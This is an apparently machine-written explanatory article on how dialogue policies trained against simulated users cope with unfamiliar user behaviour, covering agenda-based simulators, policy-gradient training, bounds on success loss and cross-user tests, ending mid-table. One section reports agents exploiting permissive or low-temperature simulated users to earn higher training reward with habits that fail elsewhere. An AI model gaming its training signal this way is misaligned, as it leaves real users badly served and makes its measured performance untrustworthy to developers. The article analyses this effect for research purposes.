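# How dialogue policies trained on simulated users cope with unfamiliar user behaviour, and what human feedback adds

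## How a dialogue manager is trained against simulated users

A task-oriented dialogue system helps a person finish a task, such as finding a restaurant or booking a cinema ticket, through conversation. Its dialogue manager, or policy, chooses the system's next action based on the state of the conversation. Since the late 1990s, researchers have trained dialogue managers by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. This usually takes far more conversations than people are willing to hold, so researchers train the manager on a simulated user, a program that plays the user's part. Real users later do things the simulator never did, and how the policy responds depends heavily on how it was trained.

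Shah, Hakkani-Tür and Heck, in *Interactive reinforcement learning for task-oriented dialogue management*, a 2016 workshop paper from Google Research, illustrate the task with a short restaurant search:

| In words | As dialogue acts |
|---|---|
| The user wants an Indian restaurant for dinner. | `intent(find_restaurant)`, `inform(cuisine=Indian, meal=dinner)` |
| The system asks for the area. | `request(location)` |
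| The user says that it should be near Mountain View. | `inform(location=Mountain View)` |
| The system proposes Sakoon and Shiva's. | `select(restaurant_name=Sakoon, restaurant_name=Shiva's)` |
| The user asks how expensive Sakoon is. | `request(price_range, restaurant_name=Sakoon)` |
| The system replies that its prices are moderate. | `inform(price_range=moderate, restaurant_name=Sakoon)` |
| The user accepts and thanks the system. | `thank_you()` |

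A dialogue act names the type of move a speaker makes in a turn, such as inform, request or select, and usually includes slots, the attributes being discussed. The restaurant database has six slots: name, location, price range, cuisine, meal and rating. Other components translate sentences into acts and acts back into sentences, so the dialogue manager never handles wording.

Before each of its turns, the manager receives a state, which is a summary of the conversation so far. In Shah and colleagues' system, the state contains the user's latest act, the system's previous act, a yes-or-no mark for every slot showing whether the user has specified it, and a flag for whether the database holds no, one, two, or at least three matching restaurants. After the first line of the table, cuisine and meal are marked yes and location is marked no. An action is a system act together with its slots. The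 policy, which in their system is a small neural network, gives every available action a probability based on the current state. A sensible policy would give `request(location)` most of the probability at this point.

### The dialogue as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has five parts: the set of states $S$, the set of actions $A$, the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, the reward $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything from the earlier conversation that still matters.

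In a dialogue, the transition to the next state depends mostly on the user. When the manager asks for a location, the user may answer, name a cuisine instead, or hang up. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes the usual set-up as one in which the system is the agent and the user is its environment.

Nobody can write down $T$ for real people, and estimating it from recorded dialogues hardly works. Six slots with three possible labels each (unknown, known, confirmed) give $3^6 = 729$ combinations, before the state includes any acts or database flags. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) estimated in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* that even trivial problems easily have more than 100,000 combinations of state and action, while the annotated collections of the time typically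 held about a thousand dialogues. A simulated user makes estimating $T$ unnecessary because it replies to whatever the manager does, and each reply leads to a next state.

The reward in the 2016 experiment is simple. The manager receives +1 at the end of a successful dialogue and −1 at the end of a failed one, and every turn costs 0.03. The return from turn $t$ onwards is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

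$$v_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

where $T$ is now the number of turns. Take a successful dialogue of six turns. The first five turns bring −0.03 each and the last brings 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, so without discounting ($\gamma = 1$) the return is 1 − 6 × 0.03 = 0.82. Six turns that end in failure return −1.18. Shah and colleagues do not give their value of $\gamma$; a discount of 0.95 would lower the successful return to about 0.61.

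These numbers determine how readily the policy should ask another question. Success and failure are 2 points apart, so (again without discounting) another question justifies its 0.03-point penalty if it raises the chance of success by more than 1.5 percentage points. A group at Cambridge used 20 points for success and −1 per turn in similar experiments, which raises the threshold to 5 percentage points and favours shorter dialogues. Both schemes score only the outcome and the number of turns, so a wrong answer in a dialogue that still succeeds is penalised no more than a right one. This is one reason to add a judge who rates individual actions.

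### The agenda-based simulated user

The simulator in the 2016 experiment follows a design that Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, published in 2007. (A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process: the manager cannot be sure what the user said, because speech recognition makes mistakes, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and acts on those.)

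Each simulated dialogue begins with a randomly drawn user goal. The goal contains constraints, which describe what the user is looking for, and requests, which are the facts the user wants to learn. In the 2007 paper's worked example, the constraints are a bar, beer and a central location, and the requests are the bar's name, address and phone number. Shah and colleagues also draw a user profile, which sets whether the simulated user is cooperative or aggressive, and verbose or succinct.

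The simulator then converts the goal into an agenda, a stack of acts the user has yet to perform. Each constraint becomes an inform act, each request becomes a request act, and a goodbye goes at the bottom. In the bar example, the stack starts with seven acts. To produce a turn, the simulator pops the top $n$ acts and issues them together, where $n$ represents how much initiative the user takes. In the example, $n$ is initially 2, and the user asks for a bar that serves beer.

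The system now mishears the user, replies that it will look for a wine bar, and asks about the price range. Each item in the system's act triggers one push onto the stack. The price question adds `inform(pricerange=cheap)`, and the wrong drink adds `negate(drinks=beer)` above it. With $n = 1$, the user only corrects the drink, and the price stays on the stack. The system then checks that it should look for a bar serving beer, which adds `affirm()` on top. With $n = 3$, the user confirms and adds that the place should be cheap and central. When the system recommends Murphy's on Main Square, a clean-up step deletes the requests for name and address, which the system has just answered, leaving only the request for the phone number and the goodbye.

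What makes this practical is a strong assumption about the pushes. If the system's act $a_m$ has $M$ items and the user's goal is $G$, then

$$P(\text{pushes} \mid a_m, G) = \prod_{i=1}^{M} P(\text{push}_i \mid a_m[i],\, G)$$

so each push depends on one item of the system's act and on the goal, and on nothing else. That leaves few enough probabilities for a designer to fill them in by hand. A similar rule governs changes to the goal itself, as when a user who hears that nothing matches decides that the drinks no longer matter.

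Several parts of the simulation are therefore random: the goal and the profile, the number $n$, the choice among fitting reactions (on hearing the wrong drink, a user may negate it, deny it or restate the right one), and any change of goal. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016) adds a model of misunderstanding to a simulator for cinema bookings. Before the user's message reaches the manager, this model at random drops a slot, gives it a wrong value, or garbles both the slot and its value.

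All these draws choose among moves that someone wrote in advance. Schatzmann and colleagues set the probabilities by hand. Shah and colleagues wrote rules for which act may follow which, and let the profile adjust them. Li and colleagues took their user goals from 280 labelled dialogues but still had to write the rules of behaviour, which they describe as time-consuming and dependent on knowledge of the application. *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*, a later paper on the same design, names training the model on real dialogues as an important next step. Estimating the probabilities from real dialogues would make each move occur about as often as it does among real users, but an act missing from the rules would still have probability zero, however many dialogues are run.

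### The policy-gradient update

The manager still needs a rule for turning returns into better choices. Shah and colleagues use REINFORCE, one of the simplest such rules, which works on the network's parameters $\theta$ directly. The aim is to raise the expected return $J(\theta)$, and the rule estimates the direction of improvement from a batch of $B$ dialogues:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}) \,\bigl(v_{i,t} - b\bigr)$$

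For each action the manager took, the training update changes the parameters to make that action more probable in that state, in proportion to how far the return from that turn onwards exceeded a baseline $b$. If the return fell short of the baseline, the update changes the parameters in the opposite direction. Shah and colleagues compute $b$ as a moving average of earlier rewards that gives recent ones the most weight.

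Suppose the manager has become fairly good and the baseline $b$ is 0.75. The opening action of a successful six-turn dialogue then gets the weight 0.82 − 0.75 = +0.07 and becomes slightly more likely. A successful twelve-turn dialogue returns only 0.64, so its opening action gets −0.11 and becomes less likely. Without the baseline, that action would get +0.64 and become more likely. The opening action of a six-turn failure gets −1.93. Subtracting $b$ does not bias the gradient estimate, because the probabilities of all actions in a state sum to 1, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over actions sampled from the policy is zero.

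The rule gives a pointless question in a successful dialogue nearly the same credit as the good offer that followed it, and only averaging over many dialogues separates the two. The sum includes only states reached by dialogues in the batch, so a kind of user turn that the simulator never produces adds nothing to it.

### Why people could not do the training

A dialogue manager has to learn by trial and error with a user, rather than by copying recorded conversations. Schatzmann and colleagues argue in their 2006 survey that a recording shows what an earlier system did, but not which action would have been best in the long run. It also doesn't show how the user would have replied to a different question.

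Training a dialogue policy takes too many conversations to rely on real users, at least with the older algorithms. In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues reported in 2011 that policies that track uncertainty about the user's words typically needed on the order of 100,000 dialogues. Their own telephone trial, with users recruited through a crowdsourcing service, collected 2,960 rated dialogues in 24 days. At that pace, 100,000 would take more than two years. The trial itself used a faster algorithm, which reached a usable policy within several hundred calls. Kwan and colleagues also point out that a policy that starts from near-random choices puts real users off.

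In 2007, Schatzmann and colleagues ran 60,000 simulated dialogues, starting from a random policy. The average reward levelled off at about 14 points after roughly 25,000 dialogues. The policy earned 20 points for a success and lost one point per turn, so 14 points is the reward for succeeding in six turns. They then tested a learned policy on 40 people, and 145 of 160 dialogues ended with a correct recommendation. A simulator with hand-set probabilities can therefore be good enough to train a working system, although the researchers doubted that the policy was the best possible for real users.

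### Language models on both sides

By 2025 and 2026, researchers usually put a language model on each side of the conversation. One, called the agent, replaces the dialogue manager. It reads the whole conversation as text and either writes the next message or calls a tool, such as a booking database. The other simulates the user. Researchers at the Chinese company Meituan describe *MUA-RL* (2025) as the first method to include such simulated users in the reinforcement-learning loop for tool-using agents, and *UserRL* (2025) provides training environments built around them.

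The decision process carries over with little change. The state is now the text of the conversation, the action is a message or a tool call, and the simulated user's reply supplies the transition. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a text world model as a function from a state and an action to a text describing what follows, and counts user replies among its outputs, alongside web pages and terminal output. The reward often still comes at the end of the conversation. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes a move towards optimising whole conversations against outcomes that a program can verify.

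Most of these users are role-playing simulators, which are ordinary assistant models given a goal and a persona and prompted for the user's next message. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, write this as $u_t \sim \pi_\theta(u_t \mid G, H_{t-1}, a_t)$, where the next user message $u_t$ depends on the goal $G$, the earlier conversation $H_{t-1}$ and the agent's latest message $a_t$. In a single pass, the model must identify which parts of the goal remain, select what to reveal, and word the message. Such simulators lose track of goals and reveal information too early.

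Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to use the 2007 agenda. A language model first updates an explicit stack with four operations (push, pop, modify, wait), and then a model writes the user's sentence. On a set of retail customer-service tasks, with the largest model they tried, this raised a score for faithful user behaviour from 73.1% to 91.3%. The result should be treated with some caution because the same language model served as simulator, agent and grader, though they report that its grades agree well with those of human experts.

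A learned simulator gets its behaviour from real users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the human side of about 384,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. For each conversation, another language model first wrote a one-line summary of what the person wanted, leaving out the details. The new model then learned to produce the first message from this summary, each later message from the summary and the conversation so far, and finally a marker that ends the conversation. A conversation with $K$ user turns yields $K + 1$ training examples. Starting from a base language model worked better than starting from one already trained as an assistant, which Naous and colleagues attribute to the difference between the text used to train assistants and the way people write.

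Neither kind of simulator is limited to a list of permitted acts, so in principle either can produce any reply, including the question about Sakoon's lunch menu that a designer forgot. Whether it produces such replies in training depends on the prompt, the goals and the data behind the model, and a developer can find out only by running the simulator and counting them.

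## Why a policy fails on behaviour its simulator never produced

### The user as the transition function

Because the user supplies most of a dialogue's transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, replacing a simulated user with real people changes the problem itself, even if the manager, the database and the reward stay the same. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, write the two versions as $T_{\text{sim}}$ and $T_{\text{real}}$. If $J(\pi, T)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ with users who behave according to $T$, training searches for

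$$\pi_{\text{sim}} = \arg\max_\pi J(\pi, T_{\text{sim}})$$

while the developer wants the policy that maximises $J(\pi, T_{\text{real}})$. More practice with the same simulator brings the policy closer to the first optimum, which may be far from the second.

Suppose the user in the restaurant search has asked for Indian food. If simulated users always answer `request(location)` with a location, asking for one is a good action. But if four in ten real callers are visitors who don't know the area and answer by asking what there is, offering two restaurants straight away might serve them better. The state before the manager's turn is the same for simulated and real users (cuisine known, location unknown), so the policy could have learned which action is better only from the users' replies.

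### How behaviour can be missing

A simulator may leave out a user act, such as a question about the lunch menu, because no designer wrote a rule for it. If the dialogue state also has no entry for that act, the dialogue manager cannot distinguish it from some other turn, and any policy can respond correctly only by luck.

A simulator may also produce every act but not every order or combination. If simulated users never change their goals, `inform(cuisine=Thai)` occurs early and never after the system has offered two Indian restaurants. Such gaps are hard to avoid because combinations multiply quickly. With ten user acts and ten system acts, there are 100 possible exchanges and a million sequences of three. Schatzmann and colleagues' policy levelled off after about 25,000 dialogues. At six exchanges each, these would contain only 100,000 sequences of three, many of them repeats. Most of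 the million make no sense, but real users will produce some of the rest. The network has weights for each part of such a turn, but they were fitted in other contexts, so their sum may not favour a sensible reply.

Finally, a simulator may produce a move far less often than people do. If a move occurs in 1% of simulated dialogues, a policy that fails all of them loses only one percentage point of success, which is easy to miss, and only about 1% of the dialogues behind each training update include the move. If 20% of real users make the same move, success falls by 20 points. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) reports a similar effect in language models. Increasing weight decay, a common setting that shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step, damages performance on rare tokens (words or pieces of words) much more than on common ones, while the average loss barely changes.

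The best action also depends on how often misunderstandings occur. In *Learning Robust Dialog Policies in Noisy Environments*, Fazel-Zarandi, Casale and colleagues (2017) trained policies for a voice assistant at Amazon that answers questions about films. Their simulated user took its sentences from the same templates used to train the assistant's language component, which would have misunderstood almost none of them as plain text. They therefore converted the sentences to speech and added white noise until the speech recogniser got words wrong as often as it did with real users.

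Under their reward scheme, the policy earned 10 points for carrying out the right request, lost 12 for carrying out the wrong one, and lost 3 for checking with the user first. Suppose the assistant has misheard with probability $p$ and one check always repairs the mistake. Ignoring smaller rewards for how the conversation ends, acting at once is worth $10(1-p) - 12p = 10 - 22p$ on average, and checking first is worth 7. Checking is therefore better when $p$ is above 3/22, or about 14%. On clean text, $p$ is 0, so a policy trained on it would learn never to check, even though it could.

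### What an untrained input does inside the network

When an act never occurs in training, the effect on the network is easy to calculate. Take a policy without hidden layers. It gives each action $k$ a score $z_k = b_k + \sum_i w_{ki} x_i$, where $x_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ of the state is present and 0 otherwise, and then converts the scores into probabilities by the softmax function, $\pi(k \mid s) = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The gradient in the REINFORCE update is

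$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial w_{ki}} = \bigl(\mathbb{1}[k=a] - \pi(k \mid s)\bigr)\, x_i$$

If $x_i$ was 0 in every training state, this gradient was 0 at every update, whatever the return, so the weights attached to that input kept their random starting values. The same happens in a network with hidden layers, because the gradient for each weight from the input is also an error signal multiplied by $x_i$.

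The constant term $b_k$ has no such factor, and its gradient is generally non-zero for every action, including those not chosen. Training can therefore make the reply that the missing act requires less likely. Suppose simulated users never ask about prices. Whenever the manager chooses `inform(price_range)`, it uses a turn, incurs a penalty of 0.03 and gains nothing, so that action's score falls. If the scores after training are 3 for `select`, 0 for `request(location)` and −2 for `inform(price_range)` when two matching restaurants have been found, the probabilities are 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%.

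A real user now asks how expensive one of the two is, and the input for a price question becomes 1 for the first time. If the untrained weights on that input happen to help, adding 0.2 to the score of `inform(price_range)` and subtracting 0.2 from the score of `select`, the probability of the right answer rises to about 0.9%. That is a gain of 0.4 points relative to `select`, and `inform(price_range)` would need more than 5 to become the most likely action. The manager will almost certainly offer the same two restaurants again.

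Weight decay removes even the random contribution of unused weights. Each training step multiplies an unused weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay strength, and no gradient pushes it back up. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) reports this effect in OLMoE, an open language model. The input vectors of tokens that never appeared in its training text received exactly zero gradient at every step. Over the training run, the decay should have multiplied these vectors by between $e^{-26}$ and $e^{-27}$, and 250 of the 251 had shrunk to about $3 \times 10^{-12}$. If a dialogue policy's weights for an unfamiliar user behaviour had decayed this far, it would respond as if the user had said nothing.

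Language-model agents rarely encounter a token that was absent from pretraining, since users write in ordinary words. They are more likely to fail because users combine those words in unfamiliar ways, or because the simulator produced some behaviours more or less often than real users do.

### How far the success rate can fall

A bound relates the difference between two users to the difference in a policy's success. Suppose that, in every state and after every system action, the two users' next moves differ with probability at most $e$. Formally, their move probabilities overlap by at least $1-e$, where the overlap is the sum, over all possible moves, of the smaller of the two probabilities. For example, if one user answers the location question 80% of the time and asks something back 20% of the time, and the other user's rates are 75% and 25%, the overlap is 0.75 + 0.20 = 0.95, and $e$ is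 0.05.

Let the same policy talk to both users. Because of the overlap, it is possible to draw the two users' moves together so that they coincide with probability at least $1-e$, while each user still follows its own probabilities. As long as all moves so far have coincided, both dialogues are in the same state, and the same argument applies to the next turn. Over $H$ turns, all the moves coincide with probability at least $(1-e)^H$. In that case the two dialogues are identical and end in the same way, so the success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ can differ only because of the remaining dialogues:

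$$|p_1 - p_2| \le 1 - (1-e)^H$$

Lobel and Parr (2024) prove the central part of the argument for decision processes in general in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. They show that the two distributions over states keep at least a fraction $1-e$ of their previous overlap at each time step. They write this fraction as $1 - \epsilon_T/2$ because they sum absolute differences, which counts the difference twice. Their result sharpens the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. A looser version, found for instance in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), replaces the right-hand side with $He$, capped at 1.

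The table gives the largest possible difference in success rate, in percentage points.

| Chance of a different move per turn | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9 | 9.6 | 18.2 |
| 5% | 22.6 | 40.1 | 64.2 |
| 10% | 41.0 | 65.1 | 87.8 |

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of dialogues with its simulator, but real users make an unfamiliar move on 5% of turns. About 40% of ten-turn dialogues will then contain at least one such move. In the worst case, the policy would otherwise have completed all of these dialogues and now fails in every one, so success falls to 50%. If it fails in half of the affected dialogues it would otherwise have completed, success falls to 0.90 × (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5), or about 72%.

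The worst case is plausible. If the policy always succeeds with a simulated user who never hangs up, but real callers hang up on 5% of turns, it completes a ten-turn task about 60% of the time, the lowest rate the bound permits.

Lobel and Parr show that a policy optimal for an approximate model, such as a simulated user, falls short of the best policy for real users by at most twice the error in evaluating a single policy. In the ten-turn example, that limit is 80 percentage points, which rules out very little.

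Wang and colleagues derive a bound on the whole return, with a reward of size up to $R_{\max}$ at every turn:

$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the average difference between the simulated and the real user at turn $i$, again counted twice. Early differences get the largest weight because they can affect every later reward. If all $\delta_i$ are equal, the sum is proportional to $H(H+1)/2$, so doubling the dialogue from 10 to 20 turns almost quadruples the bound. When only the final outcome counts, as in the success rate, the bound grows at most linearly with $H$.

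Researchers who train agents in learned models of other environments often avoid the problem by keeping simulated runs short. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions runs of fewer than ten steps and gives the quadratic growth as the reason. A dialogue manager that receives its main reward only at the end of a conversation is hard to train on such short runs.

### Why one wrong reply leads to another

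The policy loses fewer of the affected dialogues if it can recover from its first mistake. In the price example, the manager offers the same two restaurants again, and the user repeats the question. The state has barely changed, so the probabilities are almost the same. At 0.9% per attempt, the manager has less than a 3% chance of answering within three turns. The user may also rephrase, complain or give up, and the simulator may never have produced those reactions either.

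Mishandling one unfamiliar user turn can make the next more likely to be unfamiliar too. If 5% of user turns are unfamiliar, independently of one another, a ten-turn dialogue contains 0.5 of them on average. About 40% of dialogues contain at least one, and these average about 1.25 each. If the manager's mishandling of an unfamiliar turn raises the chance that the next is unfamiliar to 50%, the share of affected dialogues stays at 40%, but they now average about 2.1 unfamiliar turns each, and the user may give up at any of them.

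Training makes recovery from confusion harder to learn. Once a policy handles the simulator well, it rarely reaches a state of confusion, so these states contribute little to the gradient late in training.

The problem is more severe for agents that learn from fixed recordings. Wang and colleagues describe a mathematics tutor trained on flawless conversations. Once it makes a small error and the student points it out, the conversation no longer resembles anything in its training data. They cite a 2011 result by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell that an imitation learner's errors can grow with the square of the number of steps, but grow linearly if an expert also supplies the right action in the states the learner reaches by itself.

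Live practice with a simulated user removes part of this difficulty, because the agent has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' tutoring test, 85.0% of final answers were correct after training on fixed conversations, and 89.3% were correct after live training with an ordinary prompted simulator. But the agent still learns only how the simulator reacts to a mistake. If real students are less patient than simulated ones, the ways of recovering it has learned may fail.

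### When the policy exploits the simulator

A policy can meet unfamiliar behaviour by chance, but reinforcement learning can also lead it towards the states where the simulator is least realistic. If the simulated user is more generous than real people in some state, the policy learns to reach that state.

A manager trained on the agenda-based simulator could, for example, learn to open by proposing an arbitrary restaurant with its cuisine, area and price. A simulated user with high initiative would correct all the wrong details in one turn, which saves two questions and 0.06 points. A real caller who has just asked for cheap Indian food might well hang up if offered an expensive steakhouse.

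The usual weakness of language models as simulated users is that they agree too much. A prompted model may praise a bad document edit that a real user would reject, or reveal the user's target text. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to edit documents with a simulated user and scored the results by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text on a scale of 0 to 100. The editing model scored 32.2 before training. After training with an ordinary prompted simulator, it scored 26.1, and its average output grew from about 2,500 to 4,000 tokens. It scored 34.6 after training with a simulator that had first learned from example conversations.

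A plausible cause of the drop is that the agent learned to exploit a permissive simulator, a danger that Wang and colleagues describe in general terms. But an ordinary prompted simulator improved the agent's results in mathematics, so training with one is not always harmful. The final test also used a larger language model as the user instead of people, and the same model had produced the conversations from which the better simulator learned. Some of the 8.5-point advantage may therefore come from training with a simulator that imitates the model used in the test.

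In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested exploitation more directly. Their agents handle customer requests by changing records in a database, and a task counts as solved only if the final records match a target exactly. A flattering conversation is therefore not enough to solve a task, but an agent can still benefit from a user who gives away extra hints.

Two agents were trained from the same 32-billion-parameter model, both with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user. The only intended difference was the user's temperature, a setting that controls how much a language model varies its choices. At temperature 1.0, the model chooses each next token with its ordinary probabilities. At 0.1, the ratio between any two probabilities is raised to the tenth power. Two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% become about 98% and 2%, and anything rarer practically disappears. At a low temperature,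 the simulated user therefore almost never produces uncommon behaviour.

The agent trained with the low-temperature user learned faster and earned higher training rewards. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on $\tau^2$-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or a different model, GPT-4.1, as the user. The low-temperature agent kept its high scores throughout with DeepSeek-V3.2, but its scores with GPT-4.1 rose and then fell. On the retail tasks, they peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. The agent trained at temperature 1.0 stayed level or kept improving with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the low-temperature agent.

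The most likely explanation for the fall in the low-temperature agent's scores with GPT-4.1 is that it gave up generally useful behaviour for habits that worked with DeepSeek-V3.2. Seeing too few kinds of reply might have made the scores level off early, but would give less reason for them to fall. Training had not broken the agent in general, since it still did well with DeepSeek-V3.2. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it learned phrasings that draw helpful replies from that model, though they infer this from the curves and do not identify the phrasings. They report the scores only as curves, so the size of the fall is uncertain, and both test users were language models.

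Raising the simulator's temperature also helps only to a limited extent, because it just makes the same model's less likely replies more common. Zeng and colleagues propose using several different models as users, along with interruptions and varied personas. The simulator can also be trained to behave realistically. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained with such a simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 on all nine user models that neither group had encountered in training.

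The LOGIGEN experiment also affects how to interpret the project's main result. LOGIGEN's best agent solved 79.5% of the $\tau^2$-Bench tasks, up from 40.7% for the model it started from, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and that test. Many of the competing agents in the comparison were tested with GPT-4.1 as the user.

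## Policies tested on users they were not trained with

Developers usually test a learned policy on the simulated user it was trained with. Such a matched test cannot show whether the policy relies on that user's peculiarities, because they are present in both training and test. In a cross-user test, developers test the policy, without further training, on a different simulator or a group of real people.

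### How to read a table of cross-user scores

A researcher with several simulators can train one policy on each and then test every policy on every simulator. The scores form a table with a row for each test simulator and a column for each policy. Scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulated users are harder to serve than others.

Suppose a restaurant policy succeeds in 95% of dialogues with the patient simulated user it trained on. A second simulated user behaves the same way, except that it hangs up in 15% of dialogues whatever the system does. The policy's success rate falls by 14 points, to about 81% (0.95 × 0.85). No policy could exceed 85% with the second user, so the fall alone doesn't show that the policy copes badly with unfamiliar behaviour. A fairer comparison is with a policy trained on the second user. If that policy scores 82% with that user, unfamiliarity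 accounts for only about one point of the fall.

More generally, the score of policy $i$ with user $u$ can be split into three parts:

$$s_{u,i} = d_u + q_i + m_{u,i}$$

Here $d_u$ is how easy user $u$ is for any policy, $q_i$ is the policy's general quality, and $m_{u,i}$ is how well the policy suits this user. $d_u$ cancels out when we compare two policies with the same user, but not when we compare one policy's scores with two users. The researcher therefore needs to test a reference policy, such as an untrained one, with both users to find out how much of a fall comes from a harder user. Subtracting the reference policy's score in each row removes $d_u$, and any remaining fall comes from differences in fit. This assumes that a one-point difference means the same with both users, which is doubtful when scores are close to the maximum.

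### A policy that worked only with its own user

Tests of dialogue policies on users they were not trained with go back to 2005. That year, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues questioned the habit of training and testing a policy on the same simulator. They built three simulated users from 697 recorded dialogues in which 97 people booked flights, hotels and rental cars using four handcrafted systems.

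The bigram model, the simplest of the simulated users, samples each reply based only on the system's last act, using how often people gave that reply after the same act. The Levin model allows only sensible pairs of system act and reply. When the system asks for a slot, the simulated user supplies it with a certain probability and may add others. The Pietquin model extends the Levin model with a goal, a memory and a level of satisfaction.

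The policies had to fill and confirm four slots for a one-way flight: origin, destination, date and time. Each slot is unknown, known or confirmed, which gives $3^4 = 81$ states. In each turn, the system has four options for every slot: request it, confirm it explicitly, confirm it implicitly or leave it alone. Hanging up replaces the option of leaving all four slots alone, so there are $4^4 = 256$ actions and 20,736 combinations of state and action, although simple rules blocked the pointless ones.

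Schatzmann and colleagues trained the policies by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After every exchange, the estimate moves towards the reward just received plus the value of the best action in the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ shrinks as the estimate settles. The simulated user's habits affect every estimate through $s'$. Training lasted 100,000 cycles, and running ten times as many did not change the policies, so insufficient training cannot explain the results that followed.

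In the tests, a dialogue earned 25 points for each slot filled and another 25 for each slot confirmed, and lost one point per system action. The learned bigram policy averaged 129.9 points over 100 matched dialogues with a simulated user, while the best handcrafted system had averaged 108.2 with real people. The learned policy therefore appeared to be 20% better, but the two systems were not scored with the same kind of user.

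With the Pietquin user, the bigram policy averaged 62.9 and the policy trained on the Pietquin model scored clearly above 129.9, a difference of more than 67 points.

Most of the failure came from the policy using implicit confirmations on their own. An implicit confirmation repeats a value in passing, as in "flying to London", without asking whether it is right. In the recordings, such a confirmation usually came with a question, and people answered the question. The bigram model could not separate the two, so its simulated user also replied to implicit confirmations that came without a question. The policy therefore learned to use them alone in many states. The Pietquin user seldom replies to these, especially when the value is correct, so the policy could try for several turns to confirm a slot without getting an answer, losing one point each turn.

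All three policies scored about the same when tested with the bigram user. Schatzmann and colleagues concluded that policies trained with better user models also work with poorer ones. The result also means that the bigram user is of little use as a test, since a good policy and one that fails badly with a more realistic user get similar scores.

### Whether people agree with the simulators

A cross-user test with a second simulator is useful only if the policies would rank similarly with real people. Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018), in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, checked this for restaurant search. They trained a neural network on 1,609 dialogues between people and a restaurant system to write the user's sentences. They then trained five policies on this learned simulator and five on an agenda-based one, each for 4,000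 dialogues. The table gives average success rates in 1,000 test dialogues, and success rates for two selected policies of each kind in 250 dialogues per policy with people.

| Test user | Policies trained on the learned simulator | Policies trained on the agenda-based simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Learned simulator | 96.6% | 45.5% |
| Agenda-based simulator | 94.0% | 99.5% |
| People | 91.8% and 93.4% | 90.0% and 88.5% |

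Tests with simulators and with people favoured the same training user, but its advantage was much smaller with people. With the learned simulator, the best policies of the two kinds scored 98.0% and 71.5%, a difference of 26.5 points. With people, the same two policies were 1.8 points apart. Across both selected policies of each kind, the advantage with people was about 3.4 points, and chance would produce a gap of that size in roughly one trial in fifteen.

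This may be partly because the people had an easier task. Every restaurant they had to find existed, so they never needed to change their goal, whereas the simulated users sometimes did. People may also adapt to a clumsy system by rephrasing or being patient, and so complete dialogues that would fail with a simulated user.

Kreyssig and colleagues also found that as training on the learned simulator increased from 1,000 to 4,000 dialogues, the policies' success rate rose from 95.4% to 96.6% with that simulator but fell from 97.3% to 94.0% with the agenda-based one. Testing with a second kind of user can therefore help to decide when to stop training, since the drop would not have been visible from results on the training simulator alone. The policy with the highest success rate among people, 93.4%, had trained for only 1,000 dialogues, but its lead over the others is too small to be reliable.

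*ConvLab-3* (2022), a software toolkit for dialogue systems, reports the same pattern with three simulators, one agenda-based and two learned. The policy trained with the agenda-based simulator did well only with that simulator. A policy trained with a learned simulator did slightly worse than it with the agenda-based simulator but better with both learned ones.

Learned simulators do not always give better results. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, compared six simulators for restaurant search and booking. Three followed an agenda and three learned their behaviour from recorded dialogues. In each group, one simulator produced sentences from templates, one retrieved real users' sentences, and one used a neural network. Each policy was tested in 200 dialogues with every simulator. Then 100 people tried each system and said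 whether it had solved their task, with half a point for a partial solution. The averages in the third column leave out the matched score.

| Simulator used in training | Success with that simulator | Average with the other five | Tasks solved for people |
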